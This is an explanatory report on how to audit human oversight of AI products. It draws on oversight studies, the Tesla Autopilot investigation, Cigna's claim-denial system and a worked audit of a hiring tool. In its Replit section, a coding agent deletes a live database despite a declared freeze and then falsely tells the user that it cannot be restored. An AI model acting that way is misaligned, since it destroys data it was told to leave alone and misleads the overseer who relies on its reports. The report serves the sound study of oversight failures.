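The exercise measured only what people liked. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) warns that favourable ratings can't show whether people recognised a wrong result. In the trial with medical students, the warning combined both kinds of message and had no detectable effect on the students' decisions. The highlighter results can therefore help a designer choose which messages to test, but they don't show that any of the messages work.

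### How developers describe their shortcuts

Interviews can explain behaviour that looks careless in a log. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers about the coding agents they used at work. Most of the oversight they described took place before the agent started, when they set limits and agreed a plan with it, or after it finished, when they reviewed the result. They rarely watched it work. The researchers suspect that this was partly because developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly.

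The developers found reviewing tiring because there was a lot of code and they hadn't written it. When they asked an agent to fix one fault, it might also change something else, so they felt they had to read everything again. Some took shortcuts, such as treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct or judging the work by the quality of the agent's plan.

How closely developers oversaw the agent also varied with the stakes. One read and approved every line of code meant for a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. A log of the prototype work would show almost no oversight, and only the developer could explain that little depended on the prototypes.

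The researchers chose frequent users, and 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The sample therefore doesn't represent developers in general, and people with less experience may find oversight harder.

### Trying to check everything

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) watched people attempt an oversight task and then asked them to design a better interface for it. The 12 participants, in four groups of three, had all graded student work in computer science or psychology before. Each had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

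Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They found this inefficient because they still had to do all the grading, and then the comparison as well. They reported feeling frustrated, bored and useless.

After reflecting, all four groups preferred to check a selection of answers. They suggested checking answers with full or zero marks, unusual answers, and those of students who had narrowly failed. Some also favoured the answers that were easiest or most fun to check, which could leave difficult errors uncorrected. One participant looked for points the AI had wrongly awarded, and felt bad about lowering students' marks. An overseer who feels this way might correct harsh grades more readily than generous ones.

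The participants were also unsure of their role. The researchers had asked them to oversee the AI, but the material looked like an ordinary exam, and one participant described slipping back into old grading habits. Two groups therefore designed interfaces with a button to finish the task but none to accept or reject individual answers.

That design makes sense if the overseer is supposed to check a sample. If the hiring product removed the button that confirms each rejection, the recruiter would be on the loop, and letters would go out unless someone stepped in.

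### Work design as a condition of oversight

*Work design* means the content and organisation of someone's tasks, relationships and responsibilities. Faas and colleagues used a model from organisational psychology called SMART, in which good work has five characteristics:

- **Stimulating:** it is varied and uses the person's skills.
- **Mastery:** the person understands the job and can tell how well they are doing it.
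- **Autonomous:** they have some control over how and when they work.
- **Relational:** they have contact with colleagues and with the people their work affects.
- **Tolerable:** the workload and the conflicts between duties are manageable.

These characteristics affect the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues describe for effective oversight. Monotony weakens self-control, and people who see no point in their checking have less reason to do it well.

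In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) studied these characteristics in a real job for three months. Eight tutors on a university statistics course oversaw an AI learning assistant that helped 159 students with their exercises. Besides teaching and grading, each tutor read anonymised conversations between students and the assistant and wrote feedback on at least five a week. A researcher sat in on the tutors' weekly meetings, and the research team ran two workshops and four rounds of questionnaires.

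At the first workshop, after six weeks, tutors called the task boring and tedious. Seven of the eight were unsure whether their feedback had any effect. One said that the problem wasn't the time it took, but that it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes:

| Change | What it did | How tutors responded |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation filter | Let tutors select conversations by features such as length | They valued the control, but the work was still repetitive |
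| Peer sharing | Let them show a conversation to other tutors, with a comment | It created a sense of community |
| Feedback inbox | Gave them comments on their own feedback | They liked it but wanted comments more often |
| Save for later | Let them set a conversation aside | They said little about it, though one used it to discuss cases with colleagues |
| Student messaging | Let them write to a student about a mistake or misunderstanding | It allowed more direct intervention, but students couldn't reply |
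| Change in the AI's behaviour | Revised the assistant's instructions once, using the tutors' feedback | They saw more purpose in the task but wanted continuing changes |

Afterwards, seven tutors rated mastery higher and the eighth gave the same rating as before. Tutors praised peer sharing in the second workshop, but only one rated the task as more relational than before, while the others' ratings stayed the same or fell. The researchers suggest that the feature may have made tutors notice how little contact they had. An auditor who used only the questionnaire would have reached a different conclusion about peer sharing from one who used only the workshop.

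### What the interface could not fix

Even after the changes, tutors doubted that their feedback mattered. The lecturer had sensibly wanted to check its quality before letting it alter what students saw, so the feedback changed the assistant only once. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the tutors had little causal power. A better screen can show overseers the effect of their work only if the organisation acts on that work.

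The tutors also lacked a shared standard. One realised that they had judged something to be a problem in one conversation but not in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can reveal such disagreements and help people discuss them, but that someone in charge has to decide how the assistant should behave. Until then, a planted-error test of the tutors would have no agreed right answers for anything that depended on that decision.

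The conversation filter may also lead tutors to miss serious errors, which the study did not measure. Tutors liked focusing on the most stimulating conversations, but serious errors may occur in dull ones. An employer that offers such a filter could also require someone to review a random sample of conversations.

The tutors used the new features for only about three weeks, near the end of term, when their other work was also increasing. They received all six features at once, and there was no comparison group, so their own comments are the main evidence of what each feature did. Neither the tutor study nor the grading workshops measured how many AI errors people caught. The studies show that poor work design makes oversight unpleasant and confusing, but any link to missed errors is an inference.

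### What a few interviews can establish

Studies this small can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. If one of eight tutors admitted to approving conversations without reading them, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would run from less than 1% to about 53%, even if the eight were a random sample.

A few interviews are better at uncovering widespread problems. If 30% of a large company's recruiters feel unable to refuse a proposed rejection, a random sample of eight recruiters has about a 94% chance (1 − 0.7⁸) of including at least one of them. That recruiter may not admit it, however. One respondent in the Google survey said that company policy required them to check every answer, and an employee under such a rule has good reason not to mention a lapse. An auditor should therefore interview recruiters without their managers present and keep the recruiters' names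 out of the findings.

Questions about particular cases are also harder to answer with a general assurance than "Do you check the output?" These five would suit the hiring product:

| Question | What it explores | What to compare the answer with |
|---|---|---|
| "Show me the last rejection you confirmed. What did you look at first?" | How the recruiter checks | The log of evidence opened for that case |
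| "When did you last disagree with the system, and what happened next?" | Authority, and whether refusing has any effect | The applicant's final result and any response from a manager |
| "How many cases must you finish today, and what do you skip when you fall behind?" | Workload | Staffing records and decision times on busy days |
| "How do you decide that a score is wrong, and would your colleagues agree?" | Knowledge and shared standards | Colleagues' separate judgements of the same cases |
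| "What would happen to you if you refused twice as many rejections?" | Motive | Targets, appraisals and the extra work each refusal creates |

A mismatch between an answer and the records doesn't prove that the recruiter lied. If a recruiter claims to play every recording but the log shows only a few, the auditor should ask them to demonstrate on a new case. They may be exaggerating, or they may be playing recordings in the phone app, which the log may not count.

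## Investigations after failures

Interviews depend on what people are willing to admit. After a serious failure, investigators may be able to demand answers and obtain crash data or internal documents that a company would otherwise keep private. A regulator investigated the first of the three failures below, and journalists and lawyers examined the second. The public account of the third comes mostly from the user and the company's chief executive.

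### Tesla Autopilot

Autopilot combines cruise control, which controls speed and distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The driver is on the loop, because the car keeps going while the driver watches. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes the driver's job as keeping hands on the wheel at all times, paying attention to the road and intervening when needed. The car monitored whether drivers were doing this and gave visual and audible alerts.

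In August 2021, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into 11 incidents involving Teslas and stationary emergency vehicles. It eventually reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the investigation, sets aside 489 of them, for example because another driver was at fault or there was too little data. The remaining 467 crashes fell into three groups:

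- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or to hit less hard.
- In 145, the car lost grip, often on a wet road, and left the roadway.
- In 111, the car left the roadway after the driver had switched off Autosteer, apparently by accident.

In the first group, 14 people died in 13 crashes. For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators had enough video and vehicle data to measure how long the hazard was visible. According to NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them (54%). A car travelling at 65 miles per hour covers about 145 metres in that time. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

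Yet these drivers had met Tesla's own criteria for being engaged. An auditor who checked only whether the monitoring worked as designed could have passed a system that treated drivers as attentive when they were not responding to a visible hazard. The sample leaves out drivers who avoided a crash by braking in time, so the 82% figure does not show how often Autopilot drivers are inattentive.

In other crashes, the driver had switched Autosteer off by accident. Turning the wheel hard enough stopped Autosteer, but cruise control maintained the car's speed, so the driver could think the car was still steering. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA examined in most detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the driver overrode Autosteer.

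NHTSA also compared Autopilot with similar systems from other carmakers. The others it tested let drivers adjust the steering and then resumed lane-keeping automatically. Autopilot resisted the driver's input and then switched Autosteer off, which could discourage drivers from taking part in steering. The regulator also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggests that the driver is not in control, while most competitors used words such as "assist". It concluded that Tesla was unusual in combining weak checks on the driver with a system that was easy to switch on and did much of the driving.

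### The recall

Tesla recalled 2,031,220 vehicles in December 2023. It acknowledged in its filing that in some circumstances "the prominence and scope of the feature's controls may not be sufficient" to prevent misuse. These controls are the alerts, checks and limits on use that are supposed to keep drivers attentive. Tesla also stated that it did not agree with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation. An auditor can therefore cite the recall as a formal acknowledgement that the controls might be inadequate, but not as an admission that they caused any particular crash.

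Tesla sent the remedy to cars as a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to the company, divides it into five parts:

| Problem | Change | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers may not know whether Autosteer is on | Optional setting in which accidentally overriding Autosteer also cancels cruise control, so the car slows noticeably | Off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers can turn it off again |
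| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks when approaching traffic controls, such as traffic lights | Applies only near traffic controls |
| Drivers may stop paying attention as soon as they switch it on | Closer monitoring just after activation | Tesla later changed the sensitivity and timing of this check |
| Drivers may stop paying attention later | One-week suspension after three or five forced switch-offs, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera | Takes effect only after repeated lapses |
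| Alerts are too small and too low | Larger text, placed higher on the centre screen | Model 3 and Model Y only |

Only the last change makes an alert easier to see. A larger alert doesn't help a driver who has stopped watching the road but still satisfies the monitoring system, because that driver gets no alert. It may also do little for drivers like those in Volvo's test-track study, who looked at the obstacle and still crashed.

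### Crashes after the remedy

NHTSA opened a follow-up inquiry on 25 April 2024, the day it closed the original investigation. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes of cars that already had the new software. Nine were frontal, six involved a loss of grip and five followed an accidental override. NHTSA had also tested updated cars with the cabin camera covered, and found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began.

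Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, took NHTSA's letter as a sign that the recall had done little to solve the problem. In Transport Topics' *NHTSA Seeks Information From Tesla on Autopilot Fix*, he argued that Tesla had tried to get away with the smallest possible remedy. The optional setting supports his criticism because it doesn't help drivers who never open the menu. But in the letter, NHTSA requested evidence and did not conclude that the remedy had failed.

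The 20 crashes don't show whether the recall worked either. In roughly the year to August 2023, NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the same three types. At that rate, about 80 would have happened between the recall and the start of the follow-up inquiry. The lower count of 20 isn't reliable evidence of a large improvement, because cars received the update gradually and reports of some crashes may not have arrived yet. Tesla had also released a separate update to reduce crashes on wet roads, which makes it harder to attribute any fall to the recall.

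In the letter, NHTSA asked for the information needed for a fairer comparison, including how far cars had driven each week on Autopilot with and without the remedy. It also asked how many drivers had turned on the optional setting, whether Tesla had tested the changes with people, and whether Tesla had predicted how many crashes the changes would prevent.

The inquiry appears to be still open, but the evidence is indirect. CBT News' *Tesla faces new U.S. safety probe over FSD software*, about an investigation that began in October 2025, described Autopilot as already under investigation but didn't name the recall inquiry. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) reports that 2,007,492 cars, or 98.8% of those recalled, had the remedy by the end of 2025. Tesla therefore delivered the update to nearly every recalled car, but this figure doesn't measure whether drivers became more attentive.

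NHTSA is separately investigating Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that also requires constant supervision. In March 2026, the regulator escalated its examination of nine crashes in which the software had failed to alert drivers quickly in fog and other poor conditions, according to the Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026). Tesla told regulators that newer software would have prevented three of the crashes. Making the alert more prominent would not be enough here, because the concern is whether it appears in time.

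### Cigna's claim denials

Cigna, a US health insurer, employs doctors called medical directors, who are supposed to decide whether to refuse payment for treatment that may not be medically necessary. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It checked the diagnosis on each claim against a list of diagnoses for which Cigna considered the procedure appropriate. If the diagnosis wasn't on the list, the claim went to a medical director to be denied.

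Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that medical directors could submit a batch of 50 denials in about ten seconds without opening the patients' files. Doctors may therefore not have looked at each claim even for the 1.2 seconds that the average suggests.

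Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It described PxDx as simple technology for matching codes, not AI, and said its purpose was to pay doctors faster for common, low-cost tests and procedures. The company also pointed out that the review came after treatment, so it did not keep anyone from receiving care. But patients could still be billed.

Cigna's strongest argument is that a doctor may add little if the only question is whether two codes match. The reported times are convincing evidence that doctors did not read the files, but they don't show how many denials were wrong. The number of successful appeals wouldn't show this either, since ProPublica also reported an internal Cigna estimate that only about 5% of patients would appeal.

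In July 2023, patients sued Cigna in federal court in California (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). Cigna responded that it could not confirm that PxDx had affected the original plaintiffs. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some claims but allowed others to continue, including those based on plan wording that required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary. At that stage a court assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the reviews were a sham.

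Cigna defended PxDx and announced no redesign, but California changed its law. Under SB 1120, in force since January 2025, only a qualified health professional may deny care on grounds of medical necessity, and only after considering the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Denying claims in a batch of 50 without reading the files would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

### Replit's deleted database

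In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with the coding agent from Replit, whose tools let people create software by describing what they want. Lemkin was both the user and the overseer. He had declared a freeze and told the agent not to change anything without his permission. According to his posts on X, the agent then deleted the application's live database, which held records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

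Lemkin had stated the freeze clearly and repeatedly, but it existed only as text in the conversation. Nothing in the software prevented the agent from running a destructive command. The freeze was therefore what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

The agent made recovery harder by telling Lemkin that he could not restore the database. When he tried Replit's rollback feature, it worked. An overseer who relied on the agent's account of the damage would not have tried it. The agent also said it had "panicked". This explanation is generated text and not a reliable account of what caused the deletion, so investigators would need the command log and a record of what the agent was permitted to do.

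Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced changes. Replit began automatically separating development databases, where an agent can experiment, from production databases. It also promised to make restoring from backups easier and to add a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code.

These changes are more promising than a warning to be careful, because a properly enforced separation protects the live data even if the user isn't watching. But a company's announcement doesn't show how well a safeguard works, so an auditor could test it by setting up an application with worthless data, declaring a freeze and instructing the agent to delete the production database. The auditor should also check whether the agent can get around the separation with a stored password or a different tool.

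### The moral crumple zone

When a system fails, the last person who could have stopped it is an obvious person to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person's position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator takes the blame for something they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

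One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. A valve was stuck open, but an indicator light in the control room suggested that it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. Early accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes, although the operators had been working from misleading information.

Tesla's recall report could lead people to blame drivers in a similar way, because it describes the defect as a failure to prevent "driver misuse". NHTSA called the misuse foreseeable, so Tesla should have designed for it, although this doesn't excuse drivers who ignored the road. A Cigna doctor who signs a batch of denials may have more control than the operators at Three Mile Island did, but Cigna still decides whether to batch claims and how many it expects the doctor to clear.

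Some overseers are nevertheless negligent. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and that an attentive driver could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The Board also criticised Uber for inadequate safety management and for failing to supervise its drivers properly, so both the driver and the company were at fault.

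Investigators can estimate how much a failure depends on the individual by giving comparable people the same task under the same conditions. If 2 of 100 recruiters miss a planted error, the employer has reason to look at those two. If 86 miss it, as a similar share of testers did in Anthropic's trial of permission prompts, replacing one careless recruiter will not solve the problem. The comparison can't settle legal or moral blame by itself, because a common mistake may still be careless.

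### What failures leave out

People investigate failures that cause visible harm and that someone reports. Lemkin had a large online audience, and reporters obtained Cigna's internal documents. A similar deletion at a small company might never become public, and neither might a claim denied unread if the patient paid the bill. Three well-known cases therefore can't show how often oversight fails in AI products.

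Even a regulator can miss many failures. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly received automatic crash data when an airbag or similar device had gone off, which happens in only about 18% of the crashes that US police record. It also found crashes on Autopilot that Tesla's data system had not detected. NHTSA therefore could not calculate a reliable crash rate, and relied partly on examining individual crashes closely.

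Successful interventions are even harder to count. Suppose an employer investigates ten wrongful rejections by the hiring product and finds that recruiters skipped the recording in nine. If they also skip it in nine in ten of the cases they decide correctly, the investigation has not shown that skipping recordings makes errors more likely. The employer would need to compare the failures with similar cases that went well.

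People often dispute the cause of a failure. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports further deaths in crashes where one of Tesla's systems was reportedly on, and describes redactions that limit what the public can learn from federal records. A system can be on during a crash without having caused it. To establish that poor oversight contributed, investigators need to know when the hazard became visible, what the product showed the driver and whether the driver could still have acted.

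## How to combine the methods in an audit

An employer could assess oversight of the hiring product in an afternoon with a checklist, or spend three months planting errors and counting how many its recruiters catch. Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a range of methods with these two at the ends. A checklist costs little, but oversight that doesn't work can still pass it. Planting errors is more informative but expensive.

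### Checklists and empirical tests

Langer, Lazar and Baum give sample checklist items that closely follow Article 14 of the EU's AI Act. For example, an auditor ticks one item if someone has told the overseer about the tendency to trust AI too much. A list like this is quick to complete and shows a company what to prepare. That matters most to small businesses without a compliance department, which might otherwise avoid AI because they can't tell what the law expects. A checklist can also be enough to settle some cases. For example, an auditor can fail a product that gives the overseer no way to refuse without running an experiment.

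However, oversight can satisfy every item on a checklist and still catch nothing. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), came across this problem among employers that use automated recruitment tools. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, most of them believed people made the decisions, because hiring managers looked at applicants' scores on a dashboard and selected candidates by hand. But the evidence suggested that managers often confirmed low scorers' rejections without reviewing them. In the ICO's case study, a manager is trained to review every score, but concentrates on applicants marked green and only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. This employer would pass a checklist that covered training, access to the evidence and a human click. The findings come from voluntary engagement rather than an audit, according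 to the ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, so they don't establish how common the problem is.

A planted-error test could expose the problem at a particular employer, but Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that a reliable conclusion often needs more than one study.

Compliance guidance can easily lean towards checklists. In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) match the Act's requirements to activities an assessor could carry out. They distinguish *controls*, such as documents and organisational safeguards, from *tests*, which measure how a system behaves. They consider the two complementary, but all seven of their activities for human oversight are controls, while five of the seven for technical robustness are tests. One oversight control is to confirm that a person can take over from the system at any time. A hiring system could pass this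 check even if the recruiter using it could overrule its rejections but never did. They don't claim that their list is complete, so an auditor can add the missing tests.

Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest running an empirical test when a checklist is inconclusive, which takes less work than testing everything. But a checklist can also give a clear result that is wrong, as it would for the manager who glances at red applicants, so the decision to test should also depend on how severe the harm could be. A sensible rule is to use the checklist to find obvious failures, and then to test any mechanism that passes if the company relies on a person to catch errors and a missed error could seriously harm someone.

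### Nine steps, and the access each one needs

The order below puts cheap steps before expensive ones, so an auditor who finds a button that doesn't work can stop and have it repaired before recruiting any test users. The auditor sets the pass marks before collecting any results.

| Step | Access needed | What an outsider can do without the company's help |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the harm and the overseer | Product documents, job descriptions | Use public documentation, complaints and reported failures |
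| 2. List the mechanisms on every route | Accounts for each role, settings, API documentation | Use a free account or trial and the public API documentation |
| 3. Set pass marks | Agreement from whoever is accountable for the harm | Publish marks before testing |
| 4. Inspect | Test account, and a way to follow an action to its result | Inspect consumer products almost fully, but workplace products often only through demonstrations |
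| 5. Test noticing and understanding | Representative users and a working copy | Recruit members of the public, or people in the same job with a mock-up |
| 6. Plant errors under normal workload | Permission to insert cases, and a safe way to stop their effects | Run a simplified version, without the real workload or incentives |
| 7. Read the logs | Event records with names removed | Collect records from volunteers, or study settings that users have published |
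| 8. Interview overseers | Staff time, without managers present | Approach current or former staff directly |
| 9. Report and set triggers for retesting | Notice of later changes | Publish dated findings and recheck after visible updates |

An outsider can prove that an oversight mechanism is missing or hard to find, but can rarely prove that it works in a particular workplace. Even a customer may lack the access it needs. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that some organisations that responded to a Dutch consultation on human intervention weren't sure they could impose requirements on the companies that develop their systems. Before it buys the product, an employer in that position should make sure the contract gives it the right to plant test cases and export logs.

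### The harm, the overseer and the pass marks

Suppose an employer with 80 recruiters commissions an audit of the open version of the hiring product. The harm is that a suitable applicant gets a rejection letter because the software garbled their answers. The overseer is the recruiter who confirms the rejection. Recruiters can send a letter from the website or the phone app, and this employer doesn't use the API.

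Gaube and colleagues provide a template for recording such details, including what each overseer monitors, how they judge risk and what they can do about it. When they filled it in for a hiring system, they found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave a problem to the other. Their example leaves the decision to intervene to each overseer's training and discretion. That may suit everyday work, but an auditor needs a rule for what counts as an error. For this audit, the rule is that a recruiter should refuse a rejection if the transcript is missing an answer the applicant gave.

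The Dutch data protection authority (AP) offers questions that help at this stage in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft. They include whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm and how they can go against it. The AP stresses that the document is not a checklist, because not every question suits every process. The final guidelines followed in July 2025, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

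Pass marks must be written down before anyone sees a result. Otherwise the employer could see a detection rate of 55% and then set the target at 50%. In *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, the UK regulator ICO expects a documented test plan with the criteria, sampling method and size, target accuracy and acceptable tolerance.

No law or standard sets the pass marks for the hiring product, so the auditor has to base them on the harm that mistakes would cause. If the product proposes 1,000 rejections a month and 100 are mistaken, a detection rate of 80% means that 20 people a month are wrongly rejected. At 95%, five are. A false-alarm rate of 10% means that recruiters overturn 90 of the 900 sound rejections. Stating the marks as numbers of people makes it harder to choose them carelessly. It also helps to know how many suitable applicants the same recruiters would reject without the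 software, because an employer may otherwise demand more of the new process than the old one achieved.

This employer sets four thresholds. At least 90% of recruiters must notice the panel that shows the evidence about an applicant, and at least 80% of those who notice it must understand it. The detection rate must be at least 80%, and the false-alarm rate must be no more than 10%.

### Testing whether people notice and understand

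The auditor inspects the product and finds no buttons that do nothing, but the phone app still shows its audio warning for only three seconds. The auditor now needs to know what recruiters notice when they aren't looking for anything in particular, and invites 50 of the 80 to a session on the website. These 50 should resemble all 80 in experience, workload and fluency in English. Most should have used the product for months, because newcomers haven't had time to get used to its warnings.

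1. Each recruiter works through 40 ordinary cases. One has a garbled transcript and an evidence panel that warns about the sound. The auditor describes the session as a study of the software in general.
2. The auditor records what the recruiter does with that case.
3. With the screen off, the auditor asks what, if anything, it indicated about the reliability of the scores. The recruiter then looks at several panels, some of which never appeared, and picks out any they remember.
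4. Recruiters who noticed the real panel explain it in their own words, say what they would do next and predict what each button does. Two people mark the answers separately against a key written in advance.

The action comes before the questions because the questions give the purpose away. For the same reason, nobody can take part in a noticing test twice. The false panels are there because some people claim to remember things they never saw. If 70% say they saw the real panel and 20% say they saw a false one, a standard correction for guessing gives:

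(0.70 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 62.5%

People can also notice a warning and forget it ten minutes later. A recruiter who played the recording at the point named in the warning probably noticed the warning, even if they don't remember it afterwards.

A sample of 50 people may include only one or two who use a screen reader. If the panel doesn't work for them, the average will barely change, so the auditor should test a separate group of several screen reader users and report that group's results separately.

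In the worked audit, after correcting for guesses, 45 of the 50 recruiters notice the panel (90%). Of those 45, 36 understand it (80%), and of those 36, 18 act correctly by refusing the rejection (50%). The panel therefore works for 18 of 50 people:

0.90 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.36

The results exactly meet the two marks for noticing and understanding, but only 36% of the 50 recruiters stopped the unfair rejection. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 50%, so the exact rate is uncertain, but even 50% would be a weak result.

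### Finding the repair that gains most

Multiplying the rates shows the most that each repair could achieve.

| Repair | Notice | Understand | Act correctly | Panel works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 80% | 50% | 36% |
| Everyone notices | 100% | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Everyone who notices understands | 90% | 100% | 50% | 45% |
| Everyone who understands acts correctly | 90% | 80% | 100% | 72% |

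Making the panel bigger and brighter, as a designer might after a poor result, could add at most four percentage points here. Raising the noticing rate by ten points would bring the total to 40%, compared with 40.5% for the same increase in understanding and 43.2% for correct action. An equal improvement always adds the most when it is made to the lowest rate. Some repairs take less work than others, though, so a new label that takes an hour may still be worth adding before changing everyone's workload.

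Fixing one step may not be enough to reach the employer's 80% threshold. Even if everyone who understood the panel acted on it, the overall rate would be 72%. If the three steps had equal success rates, each would have to reach about 93% to meet the threshold.

The calculation has two weak points. First, the rates may change when the design does. A flashing panel might catch the attention of the least interested recruiters, who would then be less likely than the others to act on it. Second, the calculation covers only cases in which the panel carries a warning. If the software recognises only 70% of bad recordings, the warning leads to the right action in 0.70 × 0.36, or about 25%, of garbled cases. Some recruiters may also spot a garbled transcript without a warning, and auditors can estimate how often that happens in ordinary work with a planted-error test, but not from the session.

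### How many errors to plant

Over three months, each of the 30 recruiters who missed the session receives two garbled cases (60 planted errors in total) and two comparable sound ones, hidden among thousands of real applicants.

If the recruiters caught all 60 planted errors, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%. If the miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit for *p* is usually taken as the value that makes this chance 5%. For 60 trials, that limit is 4.9%. The *rule of three* approximates the limit as 3/*n*, which gives 5% here. To bring the limit down to 1%, the auditor would need about 300 planted errors and no misses.

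The 5% limit holds only if the trials are independent. An auditor who gives ten errors to one recruiter learns a lot about that recruiter but less about the other 79. A common adjustment divides the number of trials by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of errors per person and *r* measures how alike one person's results are. If *r* is 0.2, two errors each for 30 recruiters are equivalent to 50 independent trials. Ten errors each for six recruiters are equivalent to only about 21, which raises the limit from 5% to about 14%. It is therefore better to spread the errors across many people.

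A pass mark should also allow for sampling uncertainty. If the pass mark were 80% and recruiters caught 48 of 60 errors, they would meet it exactly, but the 95% interval for their detection rate would run from about 68% to 88%. They would have to catch at least 55 for the whole interval to lie above 80%, even before adjusting for the same recruiter reviewing several errors.

The planted errors should also match real ones in kind and number. The AP describes some that a person should recognise but an algorithm might not, such as a misplaced comma that makes a sum of money look like fraud. The ICO's case of the red applicants suggests also planting errors at different scores. The auditor gives 30 of the garbled cases a score just below the cut-off and 30 a score near zero.

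The recruiters catch 22 of the 60 (37%), close to the 36% from the session, and wrongly refuse 5 of the 60 sound rejections (8%). But they catch 17 of the 30 near the cut-off and only 5 of the 30 near zero. If four in five real garbled transcripts end up near zero, the detection rate in practice is:

0.8 × 5/30 + 0.2 × 17/30 ≈ 25%

The overall 37% made oversight look better than it is for the applicants most likely to need it.

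Small firms can't run a test on this scale. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), reports that about 1% of small UK businesses that handle digital personal data use automated decision-making, compared with 10% of large ones. The 1% figure understates how many small firms might need an audit, because it excludes those that describe their system as supporting a human decision, and these are the firms whose human check needs testing. The provider could do much of the work, because one good test of an interface serves every customer that uses it. Each customer then has to check only its own workload and incentives.

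A small test can show that an oversight mechanism fails more easily than it can show that it works. For example, a firm might plant ten errors for its two recruiters to find and set a pass mark of 80% for their true detection rate. If they catch two, the true rate is very unlikely to exceed about 55%, which is a clear failure. If they catch all ten, their true miss rate could still be about 26%, which would put detection below the pass mark.

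### Gaming, deception and independence

A company that knows about a planted-error test can prepare for it by bringing in extra staff for the audit period, or by training recruiters to spot the test cases instead of the product's real faults. The auditor can adapt test cases from past applicants, since these are harder to recognise than invented ones. The auditor can also spread the cases over months, which makes extra staffing expensive, and keep some kinds of error secret until the end.

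Auditors can also use the logs to check whether recruiters behaved differently during the test. In the worked audit, recruiters played the recording in 41% of real cases with a sound warning in the three months before the test and in 43% during it. If the figure had risen to 85%, the detection rate would have applied to little beyond the audit period.

Planting errors mildly deceives staff, and some people will object to that. The general announcement described earlier reduces the deception but doesn't remove it. There is some official precedent, since the ICO lists "mystery shopping", in which reviewers receive deliberately misleading information, as an option. Respondents to the Dutch consultation suggested control questions to discourage routine approval, so reviewers may accept planted cases more readily if they also serve as practice. The employer can help by telling reviewers their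 results afterwards and reporting only group figures to managers.

Group figures could hide one person who approves everything. The ICO recommends a process for reviewing decisions again if there is "one rogue human reviewer". As a reasonable compromise, the auditor can hold the individual results and announce before the test what result would lead to a second look at someone's decisions.

Independence is harder to arrange. Buscemi and colleagues explain that a provider can demonstrate compliance with the AI Act through its own internal checks or by having an outside body assess it, depending on the procedure that applies. The provider's staff know the product well and can insert test cases easily, but they benefit from a good result. An outside auditor whom the company pays and may hire again has a similar but milder conflict of interest.

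Someone outside the product team should hold the pass marks and the answer key, and the report should include every planned measurement, whatever the result. Publishing the planted cases after the test lets others judge how hard they were, which they could not do for Anthropic's trial of permission prompts. The auditor then needs new cases for the next test.

### When the evidence conflicts

The results of the worked audit conflict. Recruiters notice the evidence panel and understand it well, but they catch few errors. The panel exists to help them catch errors, so the detection rate decides whether it is effective. The results for noticing and understanding are still useful, because the designer can look for a cause other than poor visibility or clarity.

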